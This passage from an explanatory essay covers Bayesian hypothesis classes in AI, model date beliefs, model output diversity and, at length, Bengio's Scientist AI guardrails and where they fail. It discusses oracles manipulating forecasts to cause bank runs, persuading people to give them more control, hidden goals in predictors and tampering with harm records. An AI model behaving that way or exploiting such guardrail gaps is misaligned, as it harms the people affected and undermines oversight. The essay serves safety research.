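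A very low prior would explain this. In text written before 2025, nearly every description of late 2025 is a forecast or fiction. Suppose the model starts with odds of 10,000 to 1 against the date being real, and an article from a user is only twice as probable if the date is real as if the user made it up. Three articles would reduce the odds only to 1,250 to 1. A result from the model's own search tool is much harder for a user to fake. If each result is 200 times as probable when the date is real, two of them bring the odds to 4 to 1 in favor. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how the same news could persuade the model when it came from a search but not when it came from a user.

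If the model's prior had been zero, the search results would have changed nothing. The model could also discuss 2025 at length as a hoax, so it could clearly represent that year. The orbit network, by contrast, had no token for a planet beyond 50 AU.

Search doesn't always solve the problem. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a forum post from early 2026, describes asking Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. The model answered correctly, but its written reasoning had described the news from 2026 as "alternate reality or satire". *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post from November 2025, reports that the model treated the date in its system prompt (its standing instructions) as part of an imagined future. These are anecdotes, and a model's written reasoning may not show what determines its answers. The first post also reports that the model's answers were nearly always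 reasonable.

### Controlled tests of the current year

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured a model's current year in two ways. They asked for it directly, and they also inferred it from verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model should predict "was", and after a future year it should predict "will". The year at which the past tense stops being more probable is the model's implied current year. In 13 models without instruction training, it was within 0.85 years of the cut-off date on average.

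The researchers then tried to change the year by giving 351 different years between 1900 and 2250 to a small model they had trained to expect the date in its system prompt. The model stated the right year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses was right only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. A much larger Qwen model stated the right year every time, but its verb tenses matched that year in only 53% of cases.

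Training on text with shifted dates changed the stated year but rarely the implied one. Editing the parameters directly brought the implied year to within six years of the target in all eight cases, with targets from 1988 to 2223, but the stated year remained 2022 or 2023. So the network can produce an implied year near 2223, even though a prompt can't make it do so.

Describing a model as having a single prior for the date is therefore a simplification. The model may state the correct year and still use verb tenses that would fit a date several years earlier.

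Models also tend to give the wrong cut-off date for their own training data. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the dates given by developers and models with estimates based on the models' knowledge. For Claude 3 Opus, the developer's date was August 2023 and the model's was 2021. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model's was April 2024. This is probably because people keep writing about events for years, so the data contains less about the last months before a cut-off.

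A model may also understand a claim about a recent event but have no evidence for it. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o correctly judged 70% of claims from before 2024, but only 49% of those from after its cut-off. Some of the drop may be because the later claims were harder. A search can supply the missing evidence for such claims without anyone having to add a hypothesis.

### New proofs and new programs

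The strongest evidence that models can go beyond their training data comes from mathematics. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. If nobody had found these solutions before, the model can't have retrieved them from its training data.

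In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations. This is especially good evidence because many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, as Andreas Maier notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that training data act as a list of complete tasks. They fit better with Tong and colleagues' account of familiar steps, because a proof is a chain of small steps that each follow known rules. A proof-checking language such as Lean can express every step and reject any wrong one, so testing many chains takes little effort. Few hypotheses about the physical world are so easy to check. Uber's engineers, for example, could not have confirmed a new theory of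 how pedestrians behave without observing pedestrians.

People also supplied most of the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model behind the 722 manuscripts received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Someone had therefore already identified the question and stated it precisely. The robots with a missing feature, by contrast, had nothing in their instructions to indicate that there was a question to ask.

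Models that write and run programs can test hypotheses that their own networks would compute badly. They can in principle consider any program they have room to write, which brings their hypothesis class closer to AIXI's. But training affects which programs they try, and they may miss a simple one, as the model in *DiscoverPhysics* did.

In *The Illusion of Replacement*, Rezaee (2026) reviews 186 papers on whether language models can replace specialized models. The review separates calculations inside a language model from those done by programs it writes or tools it calls. In one of the reviewed studies, describing the same graph (a set of points and links) in different ways changed a language model's accuracy by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee concludes that specialization is "relocated rather than eliminated", because researchers keep adding back components designed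 for a particular kind of data. Rezaee screened the papers alone, so other reviewers might have selected different ones. But separating a model's own calculations from those of its programs and tools is useful, because a model with good tools may be able to test a hypothesis that it would never have proposed.

### How similar different models' answers are

Asking several models widens the range of hypotheses only if the models propose different ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 language models on open-ended requests from real users. They converted each answer into a list of numbers and scored each pair of answers for similarity. The maximum score is 1, and unrelated answers score between 0.1 and 0.2.

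When different models answered the same request, their answers had average similarity scores between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models produced identical mottos for a self-help page. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and a style. They found that answers expressing different ideas had a median similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' corresponding figure was 61%, so some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggested.

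There was also no sign of just two clusters in 750 new answers from 15 models. In 80.5% of them, time was compared to a river, but the others used a pickpocket, a glacier, a candle and more than 30 other comparisons. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so its popularity may simply reflect what people write.

This pattern again suggests that ideas missing from a model's answers are more likely to be improbable than absent from the model. If a model produces an idea in 1% of its answers, 69 attempts give an even chance of seeing it at least once. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the request to ask for something unexpected, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that telling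 models to be diverse helps, but that their analogies still have a limited range.

Neither Jiang and colleagues nor their critics had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found one in a public collection of prompts that several volunteers had answered. They tested 23 models in 13 languages, with these average similarities between two answers to the same prompt:

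| Source of the two answers | Similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model, sampled twice | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

By this measure, switching models closes about half of the gap in variety between one model and a group of people. Different models were more alike than different people in every language except Basque. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared 18 models and also found that answers from two models differ more than answers from one model, but far less than unrelated answers.

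In Davey and colleagues' study, the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores. The researchers showed that length did not explain why answers from the same model were similar, but they did not report the same check for answers from different models. So the gap between models and people is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

All of these studies measure how similar models' ordinary writing is, and models that produce the same metaphor might still give different explanations for a strange observation. A more direct test would give many models the same puzzling data, such as records of a world with an unfamiliar force, and count the different explanations they produce. Researchers could also check whether the correct explanation appears even once in a thousand answers.

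## Scientist AI: safety bounds that need the true theory among the hypotheses

A system can also use its hypotheses to judge whether an action is safe. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an AI system that would judge other AI systems' actions in this way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls it Scientist AI because it is meant to explain the world rather than act in it.

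Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what and gives each one a posterior probability. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, as a Bayesian mixture does. Before an AI agent acts, the system would estimate the chance that the action causes harm and block it if the estimate is above a threshold. Averaging matters because theories that fit the data equally well can predict different chances of harm. If two equally probable theories put the chance at 0% and 40%, the average is 20%, whereas ordinary training might produce a model that matches either theory alone.

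Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI system is dangerous only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways to affect the world. Scientist AI would have no goals and could only output probabilities. They acknowledge that a user could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal and carrying out the answers. To prevent this, another copy of the system would check the answers for danger.

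Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, in June 2025 to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to $300 million more, as Fortin (2026) reports in *ALL IN 2026*. LawZero's main publication so far, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), is a safety case that sets out requirements rather than a finished design. For example, the training data must distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", but the paper gives no complete algorithm for doing this. LawZero's researchers are now working on agents built around the predictor, according to its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

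### The cautious choice among plausible theories

The mathematics for blocking dangerous actions comes from an earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024). Nobody knows the true chance of harm, because nobody knows which theory is true. The paper therefore looks for a number that a system can calculate and that is at least as high as the true chance. Using the theory that predicts the most harm would be too strict, since almost any action is dangerous under some far-fetched theory. Instead, the system finds the theory with the highest value of

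posterior probability × chance of harm under that theory

and uses that theory's chance of harm.

Suppose an AI agent wants to open a valve in a chemical plant, and a guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. The guardrail has three theories about the pipe behind the valve, with equal priors:

| Theory | Chance that a pressure test fails | Chance of harm if the valve opens |
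|---|---|---|
| Sound | 10% | 0.1% |
| Worn | 30% | 2% |
| Cracked | 60% | 30% |

The pipe is cracked but, by luck, only one of the first five tests fails. The posteriors are then 43% for sound, 47% for worn and 10% for cracked. The average chance of harm is 4%, so a guardrail that used the average would let the agent open the valve. The cautious rule multiplies each posterior by the chance of harm under that hypothesis, which gives about 0.0004, 0.009 and 0.03. It picks "cracked", which has the largest product, reports a 30% chance of harm and blocks the action. After 20 tests, 12 of them failures, the posterior for "cracked" is 98% and the two methods give nearly the same chance of harm.

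Bengio and colleagues prove that this rule eventually stops underestimating harm if the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. The true theory must also be on the list with a positive prior, and no two theories may make identical predictions. With enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. Another theory can then have a higher product of posterior and predicted chance of harm only if it predicts a higher chance of harm, so the reported chance is at least the true one.

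The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. If none of the first five tests had failed, which happens about 1% of the time with a cracked pipe, the rule would have picked "worn" and allowed the action.

### When observations depend on each other

An agent's actions affect what it observes later, so its observations are rarely independent. For this case, Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior probability and keep the plausible ones. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest chance of harm that any plausible theory predicts.

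The guarantee is that if

α < δ × the prior of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory never leaves the set, so the guardrail never underestimates the harm. In the valve example, the prior is 1/3. For a guarantee that holds with 90% probability, α must be below 1/30, or about 3.3%. After one failure in five tests, "cracked" still has a probability of 10% and is in the set.

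The proof uses 1 divided by the posterior of the true theory. This number starts at 3 in the example and, on average, never rises. It behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $3 and plays only fair or unfavorable games. The gambler has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $30, so the posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 1/30.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated choice between ten slot machines. Each machine had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values determined which features paid. The agent started by giving all 1,024 possible lists equal probability. Rewards varied randomly around each machine's average, and a reward above a threshold made the machine explode and ended the game. Because the agent sought high rewards, it was drawn toward the most dangerous machines. Each game lasted at most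 25 steps, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

A guardrail that used the average chance of harm prevented all deaths when its threshold was low, but allowed many when it was higher. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed frequent deaths at a 10% threshold, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps gives a 93% chance of death overall.

The results for the set of plausible theories depended strongly on α. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. Values in between gave results similar to those of the average. The rule designed for independent data was also very conservative.

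Each list has a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee needs an α below about 1 in 20,000. Larger values of α worked better in practice than the theorem guarantees, but the resulting risk estimates were usually too low for actions with a 50% chance of harm. The true list was always among the 1,024, so the experiment didn't test what happens when it is missing.

### The valve without the true theory

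Suppose the designer of the valve's guardrail had left out the theory "cracked". After 12 failures in 20 tests, the posterior for "worn" is above 99.99%. The guardrail reports a 2% chance of harm and lets the agent open the valve, although the true chance is 30%. Both cautious rules give the same answer, because neither remaining theory predicts more than 2%. More tests push the posterior for "worn" even closer to 100%, as Berk's theorem implies.

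The dependent-data guarantee also no longer applies, because a prior of zero for the true theory would require α to be below zero, which is impossible. The test results do contain a warning, since a worn pipe would fail 12 or more of 20 tests only about once in 200 times. The guardrail misses it because it compares its theories only with each other.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the requirement and give an example much like the earlier one of a fair coin with hypotheses of 25% and 75%, in which the posterior never settles. They add that when the true theory is missing from the list, their result for independent data can be adapted to the closest theories on it, but here the closest is "worn". They list partial theories as an open problem, hoping to remove the need for a single theory that describes everything correctly.

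### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

A cautious guardrail may also block too many harmless actions. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior could help. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter developed this idea in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Cohen and Hutter's agent chooses its own actions instead of checking another system's. It considers its most probable world models and picks the plan with the best worst case among them, much as an infra-Bayesian agent does. When that worst case looks poor compared with what a mentor might achieve, the agent lets the mentor act and learns from the result.

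Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event of a new kind, even if the designers never thought of that event. Their proof uses hypotheses similar to the "hell" hypothesis that kept AIXI in one room. For each world model, the class also contains a variant that is identical until the new event happens and gives no reward afterwards. Because both fit the data equally well until then, a variant that takes ten extra bits to describe keeps about a thousandth of the original's probability. An agent pessimistic enough to consider models that improbable will avoid the event.

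The theorem still assumes that the true world is in the class. But in the valve example, this kind of pessimism could help even without the "cracked" theory. A variant of "worn" in which opening the valve ends all reward would fit the tests as well as "worn" does, so the agent would leave the valve to the mentor. The mentor would then take the first risk, and once the mentor had opened a valve safely, the event would no longer be new and the protection would end. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually performs at least about as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

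### Is the world model good enough?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others, describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The weak point is the reliance on the world model. A verifier could correctly prove that opening the valve carries at most a 2% risk if the pipe is either sound or worn, but the proof would not cover a pipe in any other condition.

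Demski and Garrabrant's objection to AIXI also applies here, because a system inside the world can't work out everything that a complete theory of that world predicts. The safety case nevertheless requires at least one correct causal model among its hypotheses. Bengio and colleagues defend the safety case by pointing out that their theories can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which should be enough to express every known scientific model.

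This is a good answer to the worry that the system lacks the vocabulary for the true theory, but it makes the 2024 guarantee much harder to use. Scientist AI's prior, like AIXI's, shrinks exponentially with the length of a theory. If the true theory is 1,000 bits long, a 95% guarantee for dependent data needs an α below about 1 in 10^302. The set of plausible theories would then include a vast number of strange ones. Some of these would predict disaster from harmless but untried actions, so a guardrail that accounted for all of them would block almost everything.

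Bengio and colleagues respond to doubts about finite data and computing power by proposing wide safety margins and a system that withholds answers when it is very uncertain. More computing power would also bring the system's answers closer to the Bayesian posterior. But the posterior can be wrong, and they say their theorems don't settle whether it captures the relevant dangers. Withholding an answer can also be unsafe, because a system such as a self-driving car has to do something even when its guardrail gives no answer.

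The main theorem of the safety case addresses a different danger, that training might produce a predictor with hidden goals. It bounds that probability by C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number directly, but Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because a harmful plan needs many coordinated errors and training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. In their example, a chatbot can seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If each error independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 1 in 10^20,000.

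They stress that the theorem doesn't assume errors are independent, and a missing theory is a clear case where errors are correlated. A guardrail without the "cracked" theory would misjudge every cracked pipe in the plant, even with no hidden goal. The theorem wouldn't count this predictor as dangerous, because it measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, which also lacks that theory. This isn't a flaw in the proof, since LawZero excludes honest mistakes from the safety case, but the exclusion leaves out much of what people would want a guardrail to catch.

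As with the guarded diamond, the system might report what people would say instead of what is true. The safety case therefore requires the system to estimate whether each claim in the data is true and to use that estimate in its explanations. Bengio and colleagues concede that this is only a partial solution, because the network could hold beliefs that it can't express in words.

Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider a similar pair of theories, one that predicts harm and one that predicts recorded harm. Both fit the data equally well while the records are accurate. With a small enough α, the guardrail would probably keep both. It could then block the first attempt to tamper with the records if the theory that predicts harm itself counts tampering as harm.

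### Leaving a world out on purpose

Some designers exclude possibilities that may be true, such as a system's answers influencing people. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) warns that even a system that can affect the world only by answering questions might persuade people to give it more control.

A system rewarded only for accuracy can still cause harm by influencing what it predicts. Suppose people ask it for the chance that a bank will fail. If it answers 10%, depositors stay calm and the chance is 10%. If it answers 95%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance is 95%. Both answers are accurate, but the expected log loss is 0.47 bits for answering 10% and 0.29 bits for answering 95%. A system that minimized log loss and understood its influence would therefore answer 95% and cause a bank run.

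The first of the paper's two designs removes this incentive by rewarding the system only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody sees its answer. The system's best strategy is then to predict the chance of failure if nobody read the prediction, which is 10%. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues includes a similar option, in which Scientist AI makes predictions for an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

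The exclusion also prevents the system from warning anyone that publishing an answer is dangerous. If the bank had a 40% chance of failing and publishing that figure would start a run, the system would still report 40%. In the safety case, the predictor must instead estimate the effects of its own answers, but training never rewards it for those effects. A guardrail compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't. If several answers would each prove accurate once published, separate code chooses among them by explicit rules, such as preferring the one with the least risk of harm. In the first bank example, it could choose 10%.

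Learning can undo an exclusion in several ways. Suppose engineers retrain a bank forecaster every year on records that include its old forecasts. It may learn that banks tend to fail after alarming forecasts from a certain source, a pattern that captures its own influence even if it has no hypothesis about itself. If it can't learn this pattern, it may infer that the banks were weak and its alarming forecasts were right, like the instructor who believed that criticism helped. The engineers could also bring the influence back by keeping whichever version had the lowest error after release, since that would favor versions whose forecasts start bank runs. The safety case forbids this kind of selection, but it allows the results of past forecasts into the data for a later training run, so the next predictor could still learn from a world that the previous one had changed.

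Excluding a hypothesis is even harder with a neural network, because it has no list of hypotheses to delete from. Engineers could remove every text about the influence of AI systems from the training data, but the network might infer that influence from texts about how economists' forecasts move markets. Xu and colleagues' proposal to build agents that can't represent a low risk of detection has the same problem if those agents can learn from records of undetected offenses.

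The second design in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* limits the system's answers instead of its hypotheses. The system can choose only from a short list of answers that people know or strongly believe to be safe. For the bank, these might be "low risk" and "moderate risk", neither of which is alarming enough to start a run. The answers stay safe whatever the system learns, as long as the people who wrote the list were right about how depositors would react.
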